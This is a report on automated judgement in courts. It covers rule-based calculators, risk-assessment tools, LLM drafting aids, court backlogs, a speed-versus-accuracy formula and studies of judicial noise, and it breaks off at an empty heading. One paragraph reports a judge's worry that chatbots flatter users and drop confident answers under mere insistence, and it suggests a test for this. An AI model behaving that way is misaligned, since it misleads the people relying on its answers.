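# The limits of automated judgement in high-stakes legal decisions

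## What deciding a legal case involves, and which parts machines already do

Automated legal judgement is the use of software to prepare or take decisions that courts and public authorities have until now left to people. The software ranges from calculators that work out child maintenance to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a case file and write an answer or a draft judgment. This report uses "judgment" for a court's written decision and "judgement" for the faculty of judging. Automation is attractive where courts have large backlogs, because an LLM can draft in minutes a judgment that a court may take months to deliver. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, mentions a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts.

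How much do the people in a dispute and everyone else who relies on the courts gain from a faster decision? What might they lose if the time saved includes time a person would have spent weighing the case and perhaps changing their mind?

### A claim for unpaid rent

In an invented but ordinary case, a landlord sues a tenant for three months' rent, 2,400 euros in all. The tenant admits she did not pay. She says the heating was out from December to February, and that when she rang the landlord about it, he promised to "sort something out" over the rent. The landlord remembers the call differently.

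The legal term for settling a dispute like this is adjudication. A court hears the parties, finds the facts, applies the law and gives a binding result. The hearing lets each side answer the other and brings out facts that nobody thought to put in the file. When asked how cold it was, the tenant may remember that she photographed a thermometer one morning in January. The judge then has to find the facts, which here means deciding how long the heating was off and whose memory of the phone call is more believable. If the judge can't tell, she still has to decide, and the law determines which side loses when a fact stays unproven.

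The judge then applies the law, which includes both rules and standards. The lease makes rent payable by the third working day of the month. That is a rule, so once the judge has found the date and the missing payment, the result is fixed. The tenant's defence depends on standards. Suppose the statute lets a tenant pay less, by a reasonable amount, while the home is unfit for normal use. "Reasonable" and "unfit" leave an evaluation to the decision-maker, who must decide whether a flat at 15 degrees is unfit and, if so, whether the tenant should get a third off, or half. Earlier judgments will narrow the range, but someone still has to pick a figure within it.

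If the judge sets the reduction at 40 percent, the tenant owes 1,440 euros. If the law lets the judge order payment at once or in instalments, she has discretion, the authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. Suppose the lease also says that a tenant forfeits any reduction unless she reports the defect in writing, and this tenant only telephoned, because the landlord had told her that a call would be enough. Under the wording of the clause, she would lose the reduction. Many people would think that unjust, and many legal systems give the judge some way to avoid that result. Equity means correcting a general rule where it would cause injustice in a particular case. Lawyers have long disagreed about how far judges may go with it.

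The judge then explains in writing whom she believed about the phone call, why she settled on 40 percent, and why the clause on written notice did not apply. The losing side can appeal to a higher court and argue that her reasons are wrong.

Much of a judge's work is administrative or repetitive. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom has been a judge in Brazil for more than a decade, describe a good deal of "invisible labor", such as deciding which cases to take first, supervising staff and coping with outdated computers. They report that judges spend hours on electronic files of several hundred pages that differ in only a few details, then write almost the same judgment again. They also repeat a claim that some AI systems have cut processing times by more than half. Both the description of repetitive files and the figure come from IBM, which builds such systems for courts. The figure deserves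 more caution, since a working judge endorses the description.

### Calculators, risk scores and language models

Three quite different sorts of software go by the name of AI in these debates, and they produce their answers in different ways.

The oldest sort runs on legal rules that a person has translated into if-then steps. For the rent claim, it would check each due date against the payments received, add up the arrears and calculate the interest. *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026*, a stocktaking by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026), lists software that calculates maintenance for family judges in nearly every state, along with modules for procedural deadlines, legal aid and the length of prison terms. According to the paper, a user can check such a system as if running a finger along a decision tree. Plain if-then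 programs do not count as AI under the European Union's AI Act, which reserves the term for systems that infer their outputs. The drawback is that a programmer has to foresee everything. In the rent claim, a person has to enter the 40 percent reduction before the program can subtract it.

A risk assessment tool scores how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. Its makers start from the records of past defendants whose later conduct they know. They choose some characteristics, such as age and earlier missed court dates, and a statistical procedure finds the weight for each that best reproduces what those people went on to do. In one common form, logistic regression, the program first computes a weighted sum for the new defendant,

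z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the person's characteristics and the b's the weights, and then turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If, for illustration, b₀ is −2 and each earlier missed court date adds 0.7, someone who has never missed one gets a probability of about 12 percent, and someone who has missed two gets about 35 percent. Courts often see only a band, such as low or high. The calculation doesn't settle whether 35 percent is enough to keep someone in jail, which depends on how one weighs liberty against risk. Ferrari and colleagues class such tools as predictive AI, which uses historical data to inform decisions about the future. They suit bail decisions, where a judge has to guess whether a defendant will come back for trial. They are of little use in our landlord and tenant case, unless the judge wants an estimate of whether the tenant would keep up her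 instalments.

An LLM is also statistical, but it produces text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and further training steers it towards useful answers. Given a case file and an instruction, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An LLM can handle a word like "reasonable", where the calculator has to stop, because the LLM's weights were shaped by a great many arguments over what is reasonable, quite possibly including some about cold flats. The same process can produce a precedent that does not exist, an error known as a hallucination. It can also produce a fluent paragraph on why the tenant's account of the phone call is more convincing, even where the file gives no grounds for preferring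 it.

### Where assistance ends

A court could use an LLM for very little of the rent case or for nearly all of it. A judge might only have it look for earlier judgments on broken heating, or might also let it summarise the correspondence and set the two versions of the phone call side by side. It could also write a complete draft or recommend a result, such as a 40 percent rent reduction and an order for 1,440 euros. These are all machine-assisted decisions, because a human decides after receiving a machine's prediction, summary, recommendation or draft. If the order for 1,440 euros takes effect without any human having decided the case, the decision is machine-made.

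A summary that leaves out the thermometer photograph may do more to settle the case than a recommendation would. The judge can see a recommendation and disagree with it, but doesn't know that the summary left anything out. The list above is therefore not a scale of influence.

The law nevertheless puts great weight on whether a machine assists with a decision or makes it. In May 2026, answering questions from parliament in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, Germany's federal government took the position that the constitution reserves judicial power to judges, that a human must always make the final decision and answer for it, and that AI may only support. The AI Act also regulates assistance. It in principle classes systems that support judicial decisions as high-risk, which brings duties of documentation and human oversight. The distinction matters to the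 tenant because, if a judge has ruled on her case, a person owes her an answer and she can ask why that judge did not believe her.

The line is harder to draw in practice. A judge who signs forty drafts without reading them has legally made forty decisions. Psychologists call a mild version of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and the German federal government counts it among the known risks. So it helps to look at how particular systems divide the work.

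### Estonia's robot judge

The best-known example of a machine-made court decision, Estonia's "robot judge", appears never to have existed. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design one for a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) was among the pieces that repeated the story. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), published after the ministry had received many questions, calls the *Wired* article misleading and denies that the Estonian public sector ever had such a project, or even the ambition. The ministry has a reputation to protect, but it would also have commissioned any such project, so it should know whether one existed.

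In 2022, Estonia had a heavily automated procedure for payment orders, the fast track for creditors who expect no dispute. One department of one courthouse handled all of them. Software tracked the deadlines and generated and sent out every document, without a signature. Court officials ran the proceedings, and some checks, such as those on debtors' addresses, were still manual. The ministry put the share of these cases at around half of all civil cases. That fits the courts' figures for 2020, quoted by NJORD Law Firm, of 45,566 payment-order procedures and 33,658 other civil matters. The ministry planned to automate the procedure further and thought that it could one day run on its own, but the machine learning it was then developing was for transcribing hearings and anonymising decisions.

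The procedure is so easy to automate because it leaves out disputed claims. If a debtor objects, the claim comes off the fast track. Our tenant would object, so her case would leave the software when someone has to decide about the heating.

### Frankfurt's air-passenger claims

Frankfurt's local court handles a different kind of mass claim. Under EU law, passengers whose flight is cancelled or arrives more than three hours late can in certain cases claim 250, 400 or 600 euros, depending on the distance. Online portals collect these claims and sue in bulk. The Frankfurt court received 19,374 of them in 2025, according to the dpa-AFX article *Klagen von Fluggästen belasten Gerichte zunehmend*. A rule sets the amount, so the disputes are over whether the airline has a valid excuse for not paying, such as sufficiently bad weather.

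FraUKe, short for *Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator elektronisch*, is a tool that the court and IBM developed in 2022 to help write these judgments. According to the Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg, in *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023), the judge enters the case number, picks a category such as weather, and chooses whether the claim is allowed or dismissed. The software then extracts the flight details from the statement of claim and proposes a statement of facts and a set of reasons, assembled from stock passages that the judge can edit.

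The judge decides the case before the software supplies the reasons, so a human still controls the result, as the ministers who presented the tool stressed. But a judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that she can't justify the result she had reached, and changes it. The ministry's description doesn't cover whether this also happens when a judge edits stock passages.

FraUKe does not appear to be in regular use in Frankfurt, although the states of Hesse and Brandenburg announced in 2023 that they had agreed to share it. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte) list it as a completed project that produced a demonstrator. They list OLGA, an assistant that helps the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe with mass litigation over diesel cars, as in live operation. A local court in Erding, near Munich airport,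 is piloting another tool, which drafts judgments in selected types of air-passenger case. In late September 2026 the German judges' association was still complaining that the courts lacked a mature application for these claims, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). The association lobbies for more support and so has a reason to complain, but its account agrees with the court presidents' list.

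Most of the software that German courts use handles simpler tasks. The German federal government emphasises standardised steps such as blacking out names in judgments before publication, where it says software already finds more than people do. Some experiments did not lead to wider use. Hesse tested Emma, a program meant to take over repetitive clerical steps, at two local courts for about a year, but decided against a wider rollout because it saved so little.

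### China, Brazil and the United States

According to Ferrari and colleagues, Chinese courts have taken automation much further. A national programme of "smart courts" includes the Same Type Case Reference system, which searches for analogous cases, analyses them and drafts judgments. In a criminal trial, analogous cases also show what sentence is usual, so even the research function of such a system may influence the outcome. Some regions offer what they call "robojudges". The Estonian episode is a reason to check, for each of them, whether a human still decides.

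Brazil has the world's highest rate of litigation, and its courts are building their own generative AI for core judicial work. National rules sort uses of AI by risk and prohibit some, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend. American courts adopted risk assessment tools early but have been slow to adopt later tools. Ferrari and colleagues think this is partly because of the concerns the early tools raised and partly because lawyers keep submitting filings with invented citations.

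## What speed is worth in justice, and what the time is for

A correct judgment can still do harm if it comes late. Someone held in prison on remand, awaiting trial, loses that time whatever the verdict. If the charge is minor, she may spend longer in prison before the trial than any sentence would have required, which gives her a reason to plead guilty and get out. While separated parents dispute where a child should live, the child has to live somewhere, and after a year a judge will hesitate to move a child who has settled, so the delay partly decides the case. Delay can also make decisions less accurate. In our rent claim, each month makes it harder to work out what the landlord said on the phone.

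Victims of crime wait too. Bennett (2026) reported in *'Inhumane' wait for victims* that in January 2026 the crown courts of England and Wales had listed more than 2,600 trials for 2028 or later, including 210 rape trials. Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, described marriages breaking down, lost jobs and illness caused by stress. In a survey by her office, 48 percent of victims had seen their trial date put back at least once. Her job is to speak for victims, and it is hard to separate the effects of waiting from those of the crime, but a four-year wait surely does some harm.

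Other people never bring their claims to court at all. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalls that his review of the civil courts ten years earlier found that the cost of lawyers, and the risk of having to pay the other side's, put small and moderate claims out of many people's reach. Without a cheap machine decision, these people may not get a decision.

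The law recognises the harm of delay. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time", so a court can breach it through delay alone, even if the hearing is fair. Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie go further in *The Legal Singularity* (2023), looking forward to software that answers almost any legal question immediately. According to Markou (2026), whose *Engineered Autopoiesis* attacks the book, they reason that uncertainty is itself a source of injustice, because people with money can exploit it and people without money can't afford the advice that would reduce it. Markou rejects their remedy but accepts that slow, expensive courts do real harm, mostly to those least able to absorb it.

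### The queues in England, Wales and India

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). At the end of 2019 it had 38,341. Almost a third of the cases had been waiting for a year or longer, according to the ministry's press release of 4 October, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the court received 28,234 cases and finished 27,837, so it almost kept up with new cases but did not reduce the backlog. At that pace it would need nearly nine months to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived.

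India's backlog is far larger. The government told parliament in July 2026 that 56.4 million cases were pending, according to ETV Bharat's *मुकदमेबाजी से आम आदमी ही नहीं, सरकार भी त्रस्त* (2026). District and lower courts had 49.8 million of them, well above the 40 million that *JudgeGPT* mentions, and 81,275 of those were more than 30 years old, according to Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. The high courts had another 80,660 cases of that age, according to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026). The backlog is still growing, with 4.13 million new cases and 3.40 million decided in the monthly figures that ETV Bharat quotes from the courts' public database. One cause is a shortage of judges. Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, reports more than 7,300 vacant posts in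 the district courts.

### Forty weeks of delay, three hours of work

Most of the time a case takes is spent in a queue, with nobody working on it. Very little goes to deliberation, which means weighing evidence and arguments while being open to changing one's mind. Suppose a case waits 40 weeks and then gets three hours of a judge's attention. At 40 working hours a week, the wait is 1,600 hours, and the judge's three hours are less than 0.2 percent of that. A program that deliberated instantly in her place would bring this one judgment forward by an afternoon, while a shorter queue could bring it forward by months and still leave her the full three hours.

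The real proportions are similar. In the last quarter of 2025, the median defendant in the Crown Court waited 9.6 weeks for the first main hearing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The median case took one hour of hearings in total, and the average was 3.3 hours. Defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury had a median wait of 48.9 weeks, up from 27.1 before the pandemic. Hearing time is only a rough measure of deliberation, since it leaves out what the judge reads outside court and includes much procedure. But waiting time exceeds hearing time by so much that a better measure would hardly affect the comparison.

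However, cases have to wait until a judge has time for them. If a judge has 1,200 hours a year for her cases and spends three on each, she can finish 400. If 420 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a year. Cutting ten minutes from each case would let her finish about 423, which would stop the backlog growing. She might save those ten minutes by no longer typing out a chronology herself, or by skipping a second reading of the tenant's defence. Both have the same effect on the backlog, so a court manager who looks only at the backlog won't know which she gave up.

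So courts can save time more safely in some parts of their work than in others. Only 42 percent of the trials listed in the Crown Court in late 2025 went ahead as planned, and the court had to reschedule 26 percent. The most common reason was that it had listed more trials than it could hear, followed by absent defendants and unprepared prosecutors. British ministers now want AI to help with listing, which, if it works, would save time without reducing anyone's time to think.

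On 4 October the same ministers gave up a different sort of saving when they scrapped their plan to let judges sit without a jury in some Crown Court trials. They kept it only for long and technical fraud and financial cases. The justice secretary, Alex Norris, attributed the decision to the strength of feeling against the plan and argued that dropping it would let him start on the rest of his reforms sooner.

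### What people do with the time

Some of the 40 weeks is needed because people other than the judge have work to do. The tenant has to find her thermometer photograph. The landlord then sees it for the first time and needs a chance to answer, perhaps with a heating engineer's invoice from January. A fortnight might be enough for both. But even a very capable machine that ruled as soon as the claim arrived would have only the landlord's account to go on.

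Time also lets people reconsider. The judge may be less sure of her 40 percent the next day. The landlord, having seen the photograph, may offer to settle for 1,600 euros. In the Crown Court, 32 percent of the trials listed in late 2025 "cracked", the official term for a trial that turns out not to be needed. The court also took some trials off its list beforehand, a third of them because the defendant had changed his plea to guilty. Some of these people had presumably looked at the evidence and decided sensibly, but others may have been worn down by the wait. The statistics don't separate the two groups, so they are poor evidence that long delays produce good settlements.

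Finally, time lets people get used to the result. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls was the judge in charge of the civil courts in England and Wales, made this one of his main points in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney in August 2026. Vos, who is enthusiastic about AI, argued that a machine can reach a conclusion in seconds, but the people affected take days or months to understand and accept it, and will need trained humans to explain it to them "in slower time".

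He offered no study in support, and one of his own examples suggests the opposite. He says that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90 percent of them without human intervention, and that its users are happy enough with that. People probably need longer to accept the loss of a home than the loss of a parcel, but needing time to absorb a decision doesn't mean the decision itself should come late. A court could rule on Monday, have someone explain the ruling on Thursday, and wait a month before enforcing it. For most losing parties, that would surely be better than waiting 40 weeks for a decision.

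Markou defends slowness on deeper grounds, arguing that law owes its legitimacy to "structured friction", by which he means the time that procedures take, the practice of giving reasons, and room to argue about what a rule means. He bases this on a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. We revise our expectations when a weather forecast turns out wrong, but a landlord whose tenant doesn't pay goes on expecting the rent because he is entitled to it, and he can insist on it in court. Expectations like the landlord's survive disappointment, but somebody has to confirm or correct them in public, which requires time for argument between an event and its consequences.

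An online platform's software can detect a possible breach of the rules, decide that it is one and suspend the account with no delay between these steps. The user can object only afterwards, usually through the same system. Markou thinks a legal system run this way would no longer be law, though it would keep law's vocabulary.

One can accept a good part of Markou's argument without defending any of the backlog. A tenant can contest a claim during the fortnight she has to reply, but not during the 38 weeks when the file is simply waiting. If one side has a lawyer and savings and the other doesn't, the long wait mostly helps the side that has them. The argument supports guaranteed intervals at particular points, such as a period for answering and another for appealing, and a very fast system could include both. It rules out merging accusation, decision and enforcement, which is precisely what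 makes several of the systems on the market attractive.

### A test for trading accuracy against speed

Suppose that a faster procedure really does make more mistakes. Whether to use it anyway depends on how many more, what a mistake costs and what the delay costs. In its simplest form, the faster procedure wins if

extra error rate × cost of an error < weeks saved × cost of a week's delay

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the largest increase in errors worth accepting:

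maximum extra error rate = (weeks saved × cost of a week's delay) / cost of an error

Suppose a faster procedure for small debts saves 40 weeks, each week of waiting costs the parties 10 euros, and a wrong decision costs 1,000 euros (all figures here are invented). The time saved is worth 400 euros per case, so the faster procedure is better overall if it makes fewer than 40 extra errors per hundred cases. In a graver case, a week's delay might cost 500 euros and an error a million. The 40 weeks are then worth 20,000 euros, but the margin shrinks to two extra errors per hundred cases, because the cost of delay has risen fiftyfold and the cost of an error a thousandfold.

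The first result should raise suspicion. If the slow court gets one small-debt case in ten wrong, the formula would allow a replacement that gets five in ten wrong, no better than a coin toss. On these figures, a coin toss now may be no worse for the two parties than a good judgment in 40 weeks. But it would do serious harm to everyone else, because people would have little reason to pay their debts if courts decided by coin toss. People keep most of their agreements without going to court, partly because they can guess what a court would do. The formula leaves out this wider harm because it includes only effects within the case.

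It also adds up losses that fall on different people. Delay harms everyone in the queue to some degree, while an error may ruin one person's life, and a total in euros hides that difference. Delay can even benefit one side, such as a debtor who gets to pay later. Some losses have no sensible price. Courts put a figure on a year of wrongful imprisonment when they award compensation, but few people would agree in advance to be wrongly imprisoned for that sum. The error rate is also hard to measure, because most legal disputes have no known right answer to check a judgment against.

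The formula should count only the weeks the machine saves over the best alternative, not all 40. That alternative might be a human court with a decent listing system and its vacancies filled. If such a court could decide the grave case in 15 weeks, the machine would save only those 15. They are worth 7,500 euros, which lowers the tolerable margin from two percentage points to 0.75.

This arithmetic is unnecessary if the machine is at least as accurate as the judge, as Vos expects it eventually will be. Human judges also make mistakes, and they differ from one another in similar cases. If the machine adds no errors, the faster decision is better on this test, even where delay does very little harm.

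### Does thinking longer help?

The case for protecting a judge's three hours assumes that the time helps her decide better. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) examined how much judges reflect by giving 252 trial judges in Florida the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the judge has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but most people first think of ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

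The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three. About a third got none right, and about one in seven got all three. Those who answered incorrectly mostly gave the intuitive answer. Guthrie and his colleagues concluded that judges, like other people, start from intuition and only sometimes correct it by deliberating. They recommended giving judges more time and having them write out their reasons more often.

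The result is a little embarrassing for judges, but it doesn't settle much about the value of more time. The judges were solving puzzles at a conference, without parties or arguments before them, and the researchers didn't vary how long they had. The experiment suggests that judges make plenty of errors that deliberation could correct, but it doesn't show whether a third hour on the rent case would correct any.

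Other experiments used legal problems. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a US federal magistrate judge, cites one in which 167 judges holding the same office were susceptible to anchoring, meaning that a number they had seen influenced their later estimates. A later study found that even irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. She reads the research as showing that judges can sometimes correct for a bias if they know about it and want to, but that knowing about biases in general isn't enough. If she is right, extra time helps only judges who use it to test their first impressions rather than to collect support for them.

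Dominguez Braswell would like software to interrupt that habit. It might record which way the judge leans after a first reading and show her that note at the end, or prompt her to frame the issue in her own words and then show her version beside the parties' briefs. Each pause would last seconds. Dominguez Braswell argues that current tools mostly do the opposite, because they combine the chronology, the framing and the research into one polished answer. This is only a proposal, and she concedes that a badly designed pause could reinforce a judge's first instinct.

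Any comparison with machines should also start from the deliberation that people's cases actually get. Briggs cites a December 2025 study which found that Brazilian judges average nine decisions per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 53 minutes for each, without allowing for a lunch break. A defence of human judgement that assumes a judge deliberates for a week doesn't describe those courts.

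### Whether a machine deliberates

Many current LLMs write a long intermediate text before they answer. Given the rent case, such a model might first write that the tenant forfeits her reduction because she never complained in writing, then bring up the landlord's assurance that a call would be enough, and end with the opposite result. The intermediate text can change the answer, so this process looks a lot like deliberation, if deliberation means weighing arguments before a decision, with the possibility of a change of mind. It would be odd to deny that it is deliberation only because it took 40 seconds.

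The reason the answer changes matters more. Vos reports the worries of Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, who is more cautious about AI than Vos is. Bell worries, among other things, that chatbots tend to flatter users and calmly withdraw confident answers when challenged. If a judge changed her mind whenever a party frowned, we wouldn't call it deliberation. One could test a model for this by giving it the same objection twice, once with a good reason and once with mere insistence. It should change its answer only when given the good reason.

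Even a model that passed would replace only one part of the procedure. Its reasoning might replace the judge's three hours, but the tenant and the landlord would still need the fortnight to look for her photograph and his invoice, because longer reasoning can't supply evidence that is missing from the file.

### Lord Briggs's tsunami

So far the number of cases has stayed fixed while the courts got faster, but in his Oxford speech in May 2026 Briggs predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims from people without lawyers. Anyone with reasonable computer skills can now describe a grievance to a free or cheap LLM and get back a passable statement of claim. It won't be as good as a lawyer's and may contain invented material, but it will be enough to start a case.

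An LLM can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer just to read it. If the judge with 1,200 hours a year gets 600 cases instead of 400, she can give each one two hours instead of three, or keep to three hours and let the backlog grow by 200 cases a year. Her court could hire another judge, but Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for one. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic, and the criminal backlog takes priority for public money. Briggs also rules out raising court fees to keep claims down.

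Briggs was making a forecast and gave no count of new claims. Vos, three months later, treated the rise as already under way and was more positive about it. He argued that more cases mean more people can use the courts, and his colleagues find that people without lawyers generally produce better documents with AI than they did before. Both can be right. Some of the new claims will come from the people whom Briggs's earlier review found shut out, and each good claim among them is a gain, even though it lengthens the queue. Others will be brought because trying costs nothing, and the court can't tell the two kinds apart until someone has read them.

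Briggs concludes that the courts will have to use AI as well, and for more than summaries, research and help with case management. Those uses speed up a process that humans still carry out, and he doesn't believe they can raise output by anything like the amount needed. If he is right, courts that save time only elsewhere will not keep up with claims that take seconds to write, and they will come under pressure to cut the judge's three hours too. Judges also need time to check what a machine gives them, which reduces any saving. To escape these limits altogether, a court would have to let the machine decide some cases, and Briggs thinks the public, who would have to live with the results, should choose whether to allow that.

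## Predicting what a defendant will do

Much of a bail decision depends on a forecast that later events can confirm or refute, whereas nobody can check whether 40 percent was the right reduction for a cold flat. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. In many American courts, one possible condition is cash bail, a sum the defendant has to deposit before release. If the defendant goes home, the court finds out whether he comes back and stays out of trouble in the meantime. This makes bail the best place to compare machines with judges.

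The usual tools are simple by the standards of modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, has nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Race and gender are not inputs. The PSA separately scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. COMPAS, a commercial tool, comes with little documentation, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

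### What the judge sees and the tool doesn't

A tool uses only recorded facts. The judge has those too, along with information that isn't in any database, such as a gang tattoo, signs of remorse, or a sister in the public gallery who promises to drive the defendant to court. Some of this is useful. But the judge may be tired, and also picks up signals that reveal little or nothing about the future, such as the defendant's manner. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk assessment, calls these influences noise. They also produce noise in the more common sense of unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases.

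The tool's forecast is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where X is the recorded facts, U is the facts only the judge sees, and ε is the noise. The functions f and g are the ways the tool and the judge turn information into a forecast. Even without U and ε, the two forecasts could differ because the judge gives an old conviction too much weight. A judge who weighs the recorded facts about as well as the tool does will make better forecasts than the tool if she gains more accuracy from U than she loses to ε.

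Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that a tool can predict quite well and still do worse than judges, and that even one that does better will change nothing if judges ignore it. Checking for each of these problems requires a different kind of study.

### How well the tools predict

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court, and 300 of them would miss a court date if released. A tool flags 60 percent of those 300 as high-risk, along with 30 percent of the other 700.

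| | Would miss court | Would turn up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 210 | 390 |
| Cleared | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 people, the tool flags 390 as likely to miss court, but 210 of them would turn up. If the court jailed everyone the tool flagged, it would jail more than half of them needlessly. The tool is right about 670 of the 1,000, whereas predicting that everyone will turn up would be right about 700. The flags are still informative, because 46 percent of the people flagged would miss court, compared with 20 percent of those cleared.

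Because plain accuracy is misleading, researchers mostly use the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who would miss court than to a randomly chosen one who would turn up, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The tool in the example ranks such a pair correctly when it flags the defendant who would miss court and clears the other, which happens 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time. It puts both in the same band 46 percent of the time, so its AUC is 0.42 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.65.

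That is realistic, since a review of six pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Another review, of tools used at sentencing, found values from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Replacing the weighted sums with machine learning has had mixed results, perhaps because a few facts about age and criminal record contain little extra information for a more sophisticated method to use.

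A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a tool's probabilities are right. A tool could rank defendants perfectly by risk and still assign a 40 percent risk of missing court to a group in which only 20 percent do. Few studies check whether the probabilities are accurate. Many also measure crime by arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Missed court dates are a better measure because the court itself records them.

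### Judging the judges in New York

Counting how often judges and a tool were right isn't enough to compare them, because if a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the records show whether people were reliable only if a judge released them. The missing outcomes can't safely be estimated from released people with the same age and record, because the judge may have jailed the other defendants over something she saw in court that made them riskier than their files indicated.

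*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. In New York City, defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so both kinds of judge see similar people. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and the strict one releases 80. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. Court records show how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them all. If they did better than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

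This works only for defendants whom at least the lenient judges release. For the rest, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how the defendants would have behaved. Their algorithm was a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees, which made it more complex than the PSA.

In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (here, mostly missing court) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. It could do either while reducing racial disparities. The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of those the algorithm ranked in the top 1 percent for risk, and 56 percent of those released then missed a court date. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people arrested for minor offences and jailing low-risk people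 who faced serious charges.

These gains are simulated, because no court let the algorithm make its decisions. Judges might also consider things the simulation leaves out, such as a defendant's job or family, although the gains remained when the researchers accounted for employment and marriage. Still, the study made it hard to argue that experience gives judges a general advantage in forecasting.

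### The luck of the draw

In New York, the researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges instead of predicting what defendants would do, and it did better than the judges. A plausible explanation is that such a model learns what judges usually do with a certain sort of case and leaves out whatever made them decide differently on a particular day. If so, judges could have avoided some of their errors by following their own habits more consistently.

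Studies of asylum cases reviewed in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's paper, such as *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, 2007), also found extreme differences in how judges decided, even though cases were assigned to judges at random. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found signs that asylum judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, treating the opposite decision as due after a run of similar ones, so that an applicant's chances depend partly on the decisions in earlier cases.

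Anchoring on irrelevant numbers can add to the noise. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a criminal sentence, and those who rolled a high number proposed longer sentences. They were judging a written case with no real defendant, so the effect may be smaller in court. But real judges also hear numbers before they decide, including the sentence the prosecutor asks for.

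The most famous study of this sort is also one of the weakest. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined Israeli parole hearings and reported that prisoners' chances of a favourable decision fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero by its end, then recovered once the judges had eaten. People who want to automate the courts have often cited this "hungry judge" effect since. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon objected that the cases didn't come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who do worse anyway, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016) added, using simulations, that judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch would produce part of the pattern, since decisions in a prisoner's favour take longer. Hunger may play some part, but an effect that large would be astonishing, and the order and timing of cases offer a more ordinary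 explanation.

Some variation between judges comes from differences in values rather than noise in their forecasts. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 35 percent chance of missing court and disagree about whether that justifies jail, because the stricter judge is more worried about releasing someone who will miss court than about jailing someone who would have appeared. The defendant's outcome still depends on the luck of which judge hears the case, just as it would if their forecasts differed.

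### Judges who overrule the tool

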